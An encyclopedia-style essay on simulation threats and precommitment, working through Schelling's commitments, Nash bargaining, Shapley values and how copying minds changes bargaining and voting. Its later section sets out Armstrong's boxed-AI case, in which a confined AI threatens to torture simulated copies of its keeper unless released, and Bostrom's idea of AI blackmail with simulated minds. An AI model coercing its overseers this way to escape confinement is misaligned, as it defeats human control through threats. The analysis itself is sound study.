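# Simulation threats and precommitment: how copying a mind changes bargaining

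## Threats, commitments and copies: the basic ideas

A simulation threat is a threat to harm a copy of someone to change what the original does. The idea belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and to game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. It assumes that someone could copy a mind and run the copy in an environment they designed. A copy here is a second running instance with the same memories and dispositions as the original at the moment of copying.

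Suppose Bob has such a copy of Ann on his computer and tells her he will torture it unless she pays him. Nothing that happens inside the computer can harm her. She might pay out of pity, as she might for a stranger, but then the copy is an ordinary hostage and its likeness to her is irrelevant. So why would anyone give in to a threat because it is aimed at a copy of them?

The usual answer is that Ann may not know which of the two she is. The copy remembers her life and believes that it is Ann. If Bob has put it in a simulated room where it hears the same threat, she has no evidence that settles which one she is, and if she is the copy, refusing will hurt her. The philosopher Adam Elga's case of Dr. Evil depends on this doubt. But whether Bob gets his money also depends a good deal on factors that have nothing to do with copies, and economists worked out much of this in the 1950s.

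### Threats and the power to bind oneself

A threat, in the strict sense, is a conditional promise to harm someone, made to change what they do, that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to carry out. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished a driver who promises to ram any car that does not give way from a firm that promises to cut its price if a competitor does. The driver is making a threat because the driver will not want to ram the other car when the moment comes, whereas the firm is only saying what it would want to do anyway. Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from acting, as when a state promises massive retaliation for a small encroachment. Blackmail uses a threat to extract something, and it generally needs a deadline, because a victim who can always comply later never has to comply.

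The threatener wants the threat to work and does not want to carry it out. If the threat succeeds, nobody suffers the harm, so, as Schelling noted, a threat is not too large merely because the harm is out of proportion to the demand. It is too large only if its size makes the target stop believing it.

A threat is credible if the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. This is hard to achieve because, once a threat has failed, the threatener would have to accept a loss to do damage that no longer serves a purpose. The threatener can address this through precommitment, a step taken in advance that fixes a later choice, even if that choice will then look bad. In one of Schelling's examples, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher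 price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he will not pay it, and the seller can only accept his offer or refuse it.

The game of Chicken is a simpler example of the same thing. Ann and Bob drive straight at each other, and whoever swerves loses face. The numbers below are illustrative; Ann's result comes first in each cell.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
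| Ann drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each wants to drive on if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will not. Suppose Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Bob can see it. She can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the table. Bob must choose between −1 and −10, so he swerves, and Ann gets her best result because she has one option fewer. In Schelling's own example, the driver commits himself by speeding up until he cannot stop. Schelling wrote, "The power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he got the idea as a graduate student from reviews of the founding book of game theory, without having read the book itself. Schelling (1980) kept the essay as the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the 1960 book that made the idea famous.

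The trick can fail in several ways. It works only if Bob sees the wheel leave the car. If he threw out his own wheel a second earlier, both of them crash. A commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself first, can easily end like that. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each able to make an absolutely final offer. Both may have signed before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. If a commitment rests on a contract with a third party, the other side can also pay that party to cancel it. The seller of the house, for example, could offer the holder of the bet a small sum to call it off.

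Targets also have defences, but nearly all of them must be used early. Targets can do the forbidden thing before anyone threatens them, or visibly commit themselves to doing it. They can stay out of reach, since a racketeer cannot sell protection to someone he never finds at home. They can also be too stubborn or too slow-witted to respond, and Schelling thought real stubbornness worked better than pretending because it convinces more people. Once the threatener is committed, it is too late for these defences, and if the target then disbelieves the threat, both sides get hurt.

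### What a threat is worth

Schelling's examples show how one side can win outright, but they are less useful for predicting where two bargainers will settle when neither can dictate terms. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed an answer for two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He measured each person's satisfaction with a numerical utility and asked what each should expect to get.

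Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, list the four conditions that Nash placed on a solution to a two-person bargaining problem. Changing the scale on which either person's utility is measured should not change the result. No other available bargain should be better for both people. Removing bargains that the two would not have chosen should not change the result. If the situation is symmetrical, the result should be too.

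Only one rule meets all four. The disagreement point, (*d₁*, *d₂*), is what each side gets if they reach no bargain. The solution is the available pair of utilities, *u₁* and *u₂*, that maximizes the product (*u₁* − *d₁*)(*u₂* − *d₂*), with neither side worse off than at the disagreement point. The rule does not always produce equal gains. In Nash's example, two boys, Bill and Jack, barter toys and other small goods, and the best swap leaves Bill 12 units of utility better off and Jack 5. Where the two can pay each other in money, and utility rises in proportion to money, each makes the same profit.

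If Ann and Bob have 100 to divide and both get nothing when talks fail, the disagreement point is (0, 0). The product of their gains is *x*(100 − *x*), where *x* is Ann's share. This is largest at *x* = 50, so they split the money equally.

This model has no threats, because Nash assumed that neither person could affect the other's welfare without consent. He dropped that assumption in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), where the bargaining has two stages. Each player first declares what he will do if talks break down, and those declarations fix the disagreement point. The players then divide the gains from agreeing, measured from that point.

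Suppose Ann commits to spending 10 to inflict a loss of 40 on Bob if they fail to agree. The disagreement point moves to (−10, −40). Agreement is now worth 100 − (−50) = 150 more to the pair than disagreement, and they split this gain equally. Ann ends with −10 + 75 = 65 and Bob with −40 + 75 = 35. The threat raises Ann's payoff from 50 to 65, and she doesn't have to carry it out because they agree.

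In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) use a shortcut they credit to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Let *s* be the most the two players can earn together, and *d* the lead one player can secure when each cares only about the difference between their payoffs. That player gets *s*/2 + *d*/2 and the other gets *s*/2 − *d*/2. Here *s* is 100 and *d* is 40 − 10 = 30, which again yields 65 and 35. If Bob has no threat of his own, a threat that would lower his payoff by *h* and the other player's by *c* is worth (*h* − *c*)/2 to the other player, and nothing once *c* reaches *h*.

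That seems to contradict Schelling, who held that a threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener. He thought someone might well get his way by threatening to ram another person's old car with his own new one. Nash and Schelling are describing different commitments. Nash's Ann commits to the punishment and then bargains over the money as Bob's equal, so her own fear of a breakdown weakens her position. Schelling's Ann would also commit to her demand. She could insist on 99, and Bob would take 1 rather than lose 40. The figure of 65 therefore applies to a threatener who has committed to the punishment but not to a demand.

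In both versions, Ann's threat changes the split only if she is bound to carry it out. Once talks have failed, she would spend 10 and get nothing back, and if Bob expects her to back down, the disagreement point returns to (0, 0) and the split to 50/50. Nash assumed that threats were binding. Harsanyi, who also spoke at the seminar held by Kuhn and colleagues, treated the ability to make irrevocable threats as part of the definition of a cooperative game. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, objected that players can in principle choose whether to commit, and built that choice into the model. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a repeated game with contracts than in Nash's one-off game.

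In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur studied bargainers who try to commit to a proposal but may later find they are not bound by it. As their power to commit fades to zero, every equilibrium approaches a generalized form of Nash's solution. It is therefore reasonable to treat Nash's split as the outcome when nobody can commit to a price, and Schelling's victories as what a bargainer can gain from a reliable means of commitment.

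### Copying, simulating, resetting and rewriting

A description of a game specifies who the players are, what each knows, and what each can and will do. Anyone with full control over a running mind can interfere with all of these.

Copying a mind changes the list of players by adding someone who can gain or lose, and perhaps act. Even players who cannot act may change a bargain. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's solution to larger groups, and in one of their examples a single player, the spoiler, decides whether everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 0, while the others have no moves. With one other player, the spoiler gains nothing by threatening to choose 0, because that would hurt both players equally, and each gets 1. With two others the spoiler's share rises to 4/3, and with three it rises to 3/2. Each of the others gets 5/6 in both cases. In a very large group, the spoiler gets about a quarter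 of the total. The example leaves open whether copies should be counted in such a calculation and who would bargain for them.

Simulating a player changes what the players know. Before a game of Chicken, Bob, the simulator, could run a copy of Ann, the simulated player, in a simulated car and watch whether it swerves. This tells him something about her next move. If Ann knows that he runs such simulations, she can no longer be sure that her own car is the real one. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several individuals one is, even when one knows all the facts about the world. Because simulation involves making a copy, it may also change the list of players.

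Resetting a mind means returning it to an earlier state. This also changes what the players know, but it does so by making one of them forget. A seller could quote a price, note the buyer's reaction, reset the buyer and quote a better price, and the buyer would treat each offer as the first. Resetting can also hurt the side that does it. Schelling suggests that a threatener can make herself believed by saying that carrying out the threat will teach her victim a lesson, but this doesn't work if the victim is about to forget it.

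Rewriting a player's mind changes what she will do. Ann could edit herself so that she no longer swerves, which has the same effect as removing her steering wheel. Schelling remarked that a man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A rewritten mind doesn't need to look convincing if the other side can check the edit. There is also no third party who might sell Ann a release from her commitment, though whoever made the edit could perhaps undo it.

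### Newcomb's problem and three rules of choice

How Ann should respond depends on what counts as a good reason for a choice, and decision theorists disagree about that. Their standard test is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor sets out a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if it expected him to take both. The predictor has already made its prediction when he chooses. The puzzle does not depend on how the predictor works, but one obvious method is to run a copy of the chooser and see what it does.

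Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. Taking both boxes cannot change what is already in the opaque one, and it always brings in $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so an agent who follows this theory takes both. He will usually find the opaque box empty. He can foresee this, so he would have precommitted to taking only the opaque box if someone had offered him a way to do so before the prediction, because that would have caused the million to be there.

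Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes they are evidence for. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, someone who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box. Critics reply that he is choosing the act that gives him good news instead of the act that gives him the better result, since his choice doesn't change what is in the boxes.

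Updateless decision theory ranks policies, which are rules for what an agent will do in every situation he might face. The agent asks which policy would have been best to adopt beforehand, and follows it even if he later learns things that make it look like a bad choice. He also takes one box in the standard version of Newcomb's problem. He differs from the evidential agent when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the big one only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind if they saw it full. An evidential agent who can see the million learns nothing more about it from his own choice, so he takes both boxes, and a good predictor will therefore seldom have filled the big one for him. The updateless agent leaves the $1,000. He can commit himself this way without physically removing any of his options, and a blackmailer who can predict him has to take his policy on threats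 into account.

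## Copies as extra parties to a bargain

Suppose Ann makes a copy of herself before she and Bob divide 100. Whether this helps her depends on what Bob needs from her. If the money is in a safe with one lock per person, each of which only its owner can open, Bob has to satisfy both Anns. Standard theory predicts that their combined share then rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the safe instead opens with a combination that Ann has memorised, the copy remembers it too, so Bob can deal with whichever Ann asks for less. In that case, the theory predicts that their combined share falls to 1/3 or to nothing.

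### When every copy must consent

Nash's model gives every bargainer a veto, because an agreement must be unanimous and a single refusal brings about the disagreement point (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). In larger groups, Nash's rule still selects the agreement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains.

When two Anns and one Bob divide 100, and nobody gets anything if talks fail, the Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their three shares. The product is largest when the shares are equal, so each of the three gets 33⅓ and Ann's side gets 66⅔. Ann's side gains from the copy because it now holds two of the three vetoes, not because anyone has become a better negotiator or changed their mind about money.

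Kalai (1977) generalized this in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*. He showed that the solutions that meet all of Nash's conditions except symmetry are exactly those that come from replicating the players and applying the symmetric solution. With *p* copies of Ann who each get *x*, and *q* copies of Bob who each get *y*, the product of gains is *x*^*p* *y*^*q*. If *x* + *y* = 1, it is largest at *x* = *p*/(*p* + *q*). For two Anns and one Bob, the product is *x*²(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 2/3, where its slope, 2*x* − 3*x*², falls to zero.

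Economists usually scale the two exponents so that they add up to 1. In *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Anbarci and Sun (2012) maximize (*x₁* − *d₁*)^α × (*x₂* − *d₂*)^(1−α), where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Kıbrıs reads the weights as bargaining power, which is rather vague when the source of the power is unknown. Kalai's result makes it more concrete, since a person with a weight of 2/3 does as well as two people would against one.

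How much each Ann gets depends on whether the two must divide their side's share. If the parties are bargaining over something both Anns can enjoy in full, such as the rules of a house they all live in, each Ann benefits from the full 2/3. If they are bargaining over money, each Ann gets 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 Ann would have had on her own. In that case, she gains by copying herself only if she cares about her side's total or if the copy will hand over its money. The copy will remember making that plan, but may be less willing to follow it when the money is its own.

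Extra vetoes also make a threat more valuable. Ann's threat to spend 10 to cost Bob 40 brought her 65 when she bargained alone. If there are two Anns, and the punishment still costs them 10 in total, they get two thirds of the 150 gained by agreeing. They end with −10 + 100 = 90 between them, and Bob ends with 10.

But a copy also gives others one more person to threaten. Kohlberg and Neyman's spoiler can make a useful threat against two other players but not against one. If Ann were the only other player, having a copy would cut her payoff from 1 to 5/6, even though the copy adds a full unit to the total.

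A veto may not be enough, because the result also depends on who makes the offers. Anbarci and Sun review several models in which a randomly chosen player makes each proposal and talks may collapse after a refusal. As the risk of collapse approaches zero, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution in which each player's weight is that player's chance of proposing. If all three people are equally likely to propose, Ann's side makes two thirds of the proposals and gets two thirds of the money. If each side instead makes half the proposals, the second Ann adds nothing to her side's share, even though she can still refuse any deal.

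### Merging, and the right to talk

If a person can gain by becoming two parties to a bargain, then two people who bargain as a single party should be able to lose. Harsanyi pointed out this possible loss in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox because people usually form unions and cartels to get a better deal. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga give formulas for the size of the loss in *Bargaining and membership*.

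Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga use the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value, which is a standard way of sharing out what a group can earn. Under the Shapley value, each player gets the average amount they would add if the players arrived one at a time in random order. Suppose that three people can earn 1 together and any fewer earn nothing. Whoever arrives last adds the whole 1, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. The Owen value counts only the orders in which the members of a group arrive together. If two of the three form a group, it arrives last half the time, so its members get 1/4 each and the outsider's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

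Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, use a generalized Nash solution and also conclude that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees. They argue that a group that bargains as one person keeps only one of its several "rights to talk", which benefits the outsiders.

One remedy is to let people join a group without giving up their turns to speak. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, built a bargaining game that allows this. In each group, a randomly chosen member drafts a proposal, which the other members must accept. One group's proposal is then chosen at random and put to everybody else, with a group of two twice as likely to be chosen as a single person. If someone outside the group refuses, either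 the bargaining starts again or the whole group drops out.

Vidal-Puga tried the game on an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which two players join forces against a third. In one version, the two partners have different information and can't cooperate fully without the third player. The Owen value then gives each partner 109/96 if they bargain separately and 108/96 if they join. If they join but keep their turns, each gets 112/96. In the published version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012) showed that the paradox disappears for all convex games, in which a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The three-way split is a convex game, and in it the merged pair keeps its 2/3.

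Unfortunately, this remedy lets people gain by bringing along someone useless. Vidal-Puga starts with two players who can earn 1 together, so each expects 1/2. He then adds a third player who contributes nothing, and lets him join the second. The pair now gets 8/12, of which the third player keeps only 1/12, leaving the second with 7/12. Vidal-Puga defends this by quoting the game theorists Hart and Kurz, who noted that "I will have to check this with my wife/husband" can be a good bargaining line. That defence is plausible for a couple if the spouse really does have to be persuaded, but less so for Ann if she can make another copy of herself whenever she negotiates.

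How much a group's size should count therefore depends on the rule chosen. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, found a family of solutions in which a group of *c* people has bargaining power proportional to *c*^α, where α is any non-negative constant. If shares are proportional to power, two Anns facing one Bob would together get 1/2 when α is 0, 2/3 when α is 1 and 4/5 when α is 2.

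How a group approves a deal can matter more than how many members it has. In Sethi and Yoo's model in *Group bargaining*, two groups divide a fixed sum, and each must ratify the deal by some supermajority of its members. The total a group receives does not depend on its size, but it rises with the supermajority it requires. In this model, Ann would gain nothing by going from ten copies to a hundred under the same ratification rule, but she could gain by requiring a larger supermajority of her existing copies.

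All of these models assume that each party knows what a deal is worth to the others. Konrad and Cusack (2012) dropped that assumption and found that members of a coalition tend to do better than they would negotiating separately, particularly when their objectives are not always perfectly aligned. Recent copies of the same person would often have closely aligned objectives, so they may gain less from a coalition than ordinary allies do.

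### When any one copy will do

Bargaining gets harder to analyse once some of the players can make a deal without the rest. Hart's *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* treats this as a separate problem from bargaining in which everyone has to agree. Ray and Vohra (2025) write that there is still no widely applicable account of how a group would divide a surplus when smaller coalitions have options of their own. But a very simple example can explain much of what happens with copies.

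One player has a left glove and another has a right glove. A pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. The players need each other, so each can expect 1/2. If the owner of the right glove is copied along with the glove, the market has one left glove and two right gloves. *The Solutions of a Symmetric Market Game* (Shapley, 1958) studies markets of this kind, where the value of a coalition depends on whichever type of player it has fewer of, and players of the same type are perfectly interchangeable. Perfect interchangeability is an idealization for most buyers and sellers, but it is nearly true of two copies of one worker, at least soon after the copying.

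The three players can arrive in six orders. The left-glove owner completes a pair in the four orders where she is not first, so her Shapley value is 4/6 = 2/3. Each right-glove owner completes a pair only by arriving second, after her, which happens in one order. They get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, whereas a single right-glove owner had 1/2.

The core is harsher, leaving both copies with nothing. It contains the divisions that no group of players can improve on by leaving and dealing among themselves. If one right-glove owner were due to receive 0.1, the left-glove owner and the other right-glove owner would have 0.9 between them, but they could make a pair without him and share 1. The same objection applies to any positive amount for either copy.

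The same calculations work for any number of copies. The table shows the shares, as Shapley values, when *n* copies of Ann bargain with one Bob over a total of 1.

| Copies of Ann | All must consent: Ann's side | All must consent: each Ann | Any one will do: Ann's side | Any one will do: each Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
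| 10 | 10/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/110 |
| *n* | *n*/(*n* + 1) | 1/(*n* + 1) | 1/(*n* + 1) | 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) |

Adding copies of Ann helps her side in one situation exactly as much as it hurts her side in the other, but each individual Ann does worse in both.

Joining together has the opposite effects. If the two right-glove owners agree to sell only as a unit, the left-glove owner again faces one seller, and the Owen value gives that unit 1/2. Each copy then gets 1/4 instead of 1/6. This fits Chae and Heidhues's finding that coalitions can benefit their members outside pure bargaining. So Ann and her copy should insist on bargaining as separate parties if the deal requires both of them, and should bargain as one if Bob needs only one of them. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues show that two players on the same side of two independent markets, such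 as cable operators in different areas dealing with broadcasters, can also gain power by merging, even if they are not rivals.

Copying a mind also copies its knowledge and abilities, and any one copy can provide most of these on its own. A copy of Ann can give away Ann's secrets, write her reports and open her safe without asking her. Bob therefore has a reason to want a copy even if he never means to threaten it, since he could buy from the copy what Ann refuses to sell him. By contrast, a copy usually has its own veto only if some law, contract or lock recognizes it as a separate party.

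In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson applies the logic of competition between copies to a whole economy. His "ems" are emulations of human brains that run on computers and do most of the work. An employer who needs another good worker can pay for a copy of one who has already done the job well, so Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of running an em.

Suppose a job is worth 100 to an employer and an em costs 20 to run. A single em with no rivals could split the surplus of 80 equally with the employer and earn 60. If a second copy also wants the job, either one can undercut any wage above 20. Unlike in the glove game, the wage has a floor, because nobody would keep making copies that could not cover their running costs. A million copies earning 20 each would earn 20 million as a group, but they would spend all of it on running costs.

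### Would copies compete or act as a bloc?

The low wage depends on the copies competing. They would do better by refusing to undercut each other, and if any two people could manage that, it might be two with the same mind.

In this version of the earlier example of the safe with the combination, each Ann can ask Bob for either 50 or 30. He buys from whichever Ann asks for less, and tosses a coin if they ask for the same amount. The table shows what each Ann can expect, with the original's result first.

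| | Copy asks 50 | Copy asks 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original asks 50 | 25, 25 | 0, 30 |
| Original asks 30 | 30, 0 | 15, 15 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The original and the copy each earn more by asking for 30, whatever the other does. But if both ask for 30, each expects 15 instead of the 25 they could have had.

Unlike ordinary players, the original and her copy reason alike, so if the original decides to undercut, the copy has probably done the same. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between such twins is a form of Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the opaque box. Decision theories therefore disagree about both problems in the same way. A causal decision theorist asks for 30 because her choice doesn't affect her twin's, even though she can foresee that her twin will do the same and that they will both regret it.

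An evidential decision theorist estimates the probability *r* that she and her copy will choose alike. Asking 50 is worth 25*r* to her, and asking 30 is worth 15*r* + 30(1 − *r*), so asking 50 is better when *r* is above 3/4. An updateless agent chooses a policy that she knows her copy will follow too, so she asks 50 without needing to treat her choice as evidence.

Both of these agents depend on the copies still being alike. The copies begin to diverge as soon as they have different experiences, and Bob can speed this up. He could tell one of them that the other has already agreed to 30, or make the offer to one while she is tired and short of money. An agreement to split whatever Bob pays is more reliable. Undercutting then brings each copy 15 instead of 25, so even a causal decision theorist will hold out for 50. The agreement requires a contract the copies can enforce, or enough trust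 between them to do without one.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argued that competition would create evolutionary pressure towards groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman thought such groups could be much better coordinated than human organizations, which might help solve global coordination problems but would also make it easier for the groups to override human values.

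If Ann's copies were like this, most of her difficulties would disappear. They would not undercut each other over the combination. They would not mind getting only 1/3 each when every signature counts, since they would care about their combined 2/3. They could bargain as separate parties, each with her own veto, while following a single plan. Bob would then face all the drawbacks of bargaining with several people, without being able to play them off against each other.

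This is hard to test on people, but experimenters can tell a language model that it is playing against itself. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica (2025) did this with four models in a repeated public goods game, where the group does best if everyone pays into a common pool but each player does best by keeping their money. How much the models cooperated depended on whether they were told they were playing against another AI agent or against themselves. This is weak evidence about how copied people would behave, because they would also have a shared past and perhaps shared interests to go on.

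### Rules that resist invented players

If each extra party to a bargain gets an extra share, people will invent parties. This is already a problem on the internet, where one person can open many accounts. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under more than one name.

Many well-regarded rules fail this test. *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara, 2004) studies auctions where people can bid on bundles of goods. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a standard design, the goods go to the combination of bids with the highest total, and each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because he takes part. Someone bidding under one name has no reason to lie about what the goods are worth to him.

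Now suppose that Ann values a pair of items at 100, and has no use for one without the other. Bob values the pair at 80. He would lose if he bid honestly, so he enters under two names and bids 101 for a different item under each. The two bids total 202 and beat Ann's 100. The auctioneer sets the payment for the first name by working out what would have happened without its bid. The second name's 101 would still have beaten Ann, so the first bid doesn't change what anyone else wins, and Bob pays nothing for it. The same is true of the second bid. Bob gets both items free, even though Ann values them more.

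Yokoo and colleagues proved that if an auction of this kind is false-name-proof, meaning that bidders gain nothing by using extra names, it will sometimes fail to give the goods to the people who value them most.

Preventing manipulation through false names requires a larger sacrifice in voting. In *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, Vincent Conitzer and Makoto Yokoo (2010) describe a false-name-proof rule for two options, which adopts an option if everyone supports it and tosses a fair coin if anyone disagrees. Voting a hundred times for the same option then has the same effect as voting once. But a single dissenter has as much influence as a million people on the other side, which most people don't want in an election. The alternative is to check identities or make extra ones expensive.

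Identity checks stop one person from voting under several names, but they don't settle what to do about copies. A copied voter passes the check because each copy is a separate mind, with a life that the vote may affect. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds could reproduce so quickly that an equal vote for each would give power to whoever made the most of them. In a town split 60 to 40, one member of the minority could make 21 loyal copies of herself and win the next vote 61 to 60 without lying or casting a false ballot.

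The town could refuse to give copies a vote, but then 21 residents would have no say in how they are governed. It could restrict copying, which would prevent the takeover but also stop people who want copies for other reasons. Or it could divide one vote among an original and all her copies, so that the result stays at 60 to 40 however many she makes. This is close to setting Chae and Moulin's exponent to zero, so that the whole group counts as one bargainer. Dividing the vote requires a reliable record of who was copied from whom, and it fits best while the copies still think alike. A copy who has lived apart from the others for thirty years and now votes against them would still have only 1/22 of a vote.

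## Threatening a copy to move the original

Threatening a copy can put pressure on the original, even if the copy has no decision-making power and no valuable secrets. In one thought experiment, philosophers threaten a villain's duplicate, and in another, a confined AI threatens copies of its keeper.

### Dr. Evil and the boxed AI

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force cannot reach him, so it sends him a letter explaining that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and Dup is reading the same letter at the same moment. If Dup does what amounts to surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well.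 Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

Elga describes two ways Dr. Evil might reason. In the first, he thinks that he has always known such duplicates were possible and doesn't care what happens to them, so he should remain certain that he is Dr. Evil. He accepts that Dup will be equally certain and wrong. In the second, he thinks that Dr. Evil and Dup are both in exactly his current state, so he can't be sure which of them he is and shouldn't risk torture for the sake of his plans. Elga defends the second. He uses a general principle to argue that Dr. Evil should think himself equally likely to be either one, and concludes that he ought to surrender. Elga is uneasy about this conclusion, partly because Dr. Evil could have protected himself by making his own copies and threatening them with torture if they surrendered.

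Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published the other case in 2010. An AI is confined to a box, where it can only compute and exchange text with its keeper, Dave. After failing to persuade Dave to release it, the AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years. It adds that all the copies will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and repeat his experiences since then, and that it will torture only those who decide not to release it. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

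Scott Alexander calls this "simulation capture" in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). In his version, the keeper says he doesn't care about copies of himself, and the AI replies that it already made a million copies five minutes ago.

The AI has made two threats. The first, to torture copies of Dave, gives him a reason to release it only if he cares what happens to them. When the AI adds that the copies are hearing the same conversation, it also gives him a selfish reason, because he might be one of them.

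### Copies as hostages

If the target cares about the copies, they are hostages, and Nash's model with threats gives their value. Suppose Ann and Bob are again dividing 100, and Bob has committed to hurting *n* copies of Ann if talks fail. He would lose *k* for each copy he hurt, and Ann would count each copy's suffering as a loss of *w* to herself.

As with Ann's earlier threat against Bob, the threatener gains half the difference between the harm and its cost, so Bob ends with

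50 + *n*(*w* − *k*)/2.

The threat moves *n*(*w* − *k*)/2 from Ann to Bob. If there are ten copies, and hurting each one costs Bob 1 and Ann 4, the threat moves 15 and they split the money 65 to 35 in Bob's favor. This is the same split as when one player threatened to spend 10 to cost the other 40. If hurting a copy costs Bob as much as it costs Ann, the threat gains him nothing.

The same calculation applies to hostages who aren't copies, but copies are much easier to get. Bob can make more of them by paying for more computing, whereas a kidnapper has to find and hold each victim. In this example, each additional copy brings Bob another 1.5. With 40 copies, the formula gives him 110 and Ann −10, so she hands over the whole 100 and adds 10 of her own.

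However, Ann's concern may not grow in proportion to the number of copies. Suppose she considers the suffering of ten copies as bad as a loss of 40, and the suffering of ten thousand no worse. Making more than ten would then use more of Bob's resources without strengthening his threat.

Ann also can't see inside Bob's computer. If she thinks there is only one chance in four that he has the copies, the expected loss from each falls from 4 to 1, which is no more than Bob loses by hurting one. Several people who discussed Armstrong's case thought the AI would be bluffing, because Dave can't check whether the copies exist and the AI can make the threat without running them. A video of a copy begging for help would prove little, since it is easier to make a video than to copy a mind.

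In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI could use simulated minds for blackmail. He raised this while discussing "mind crime", his term for the harm an AI might do to conscious beings running inside it. The simulated minds don't need to resemble the target or anyone else, because this blackmail works on anyone who cares about suffering, and the more they care, the more they will concede.

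Threatening simulated people therefore gives an advantage to the side that cares less about them. One commenter on Armstrong's post compared a benevolent AI with one that only wants to make paperclips. The paperclip maker can extort concessions from the benevolent AI by threatening to torture simulated people on its own hardware, but nobody can extort anything from the paperclip maker that way. Other commenters replied that an enemy could threaten its paperclips instead. This is true, but the enemy would have to reach paperclips that already exist, since making new ones and melting them would leave the paperclip maker no worse off.

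### When the target cannot tell which one he is

Now suppose that the target is selfish and cares only about what happens to himself, whether he turns out to be the original or a copy. There are *n* copies, and none of them can tell that he isn't the original. The original loses *C* if he surrenders, and a copy suffers a punishment of *T* if he refuses. The table shows what the target can get from each choice.

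| | He is the original | He is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/(*n* + 1) | *n*/(*n* + 1) |
| He surrenders | −*C* | 0 |
| He refuses | 0 | −*T* |

If he surrenders, his expected loss is *C*/(*n* + 1). If he refuses, it is *nT*/(*n* + 1). The two fractions have the same denominator, so he surrenders if

*nT* > *C*.

Dr. Evil, who has only one copy, surrenders if torture would be worse than giving up his plans. A selfish Dave with a million copies refuses to release the AI only if releasing it would be more than a million times as bad for him as a thousand years of torture.

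The punishment can be mild if there are enough copies. Suppose a slap is exactly as bad for Ann as losing 10, and Bob wants 1,000 from her. If he can run 101 copies of her and slap each one that refuses, her expected loss is about 9.90 from refusing and about 9.80 from paying. The threat is then enough to get Bob the 1,000, even though Ann would refuse if he only threatened to slap her in person.

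A threatener usually doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. But for Ann to think she could be a copy, the copies must already be running when she decides, so Bob has to spend resources running them even if she gives in.

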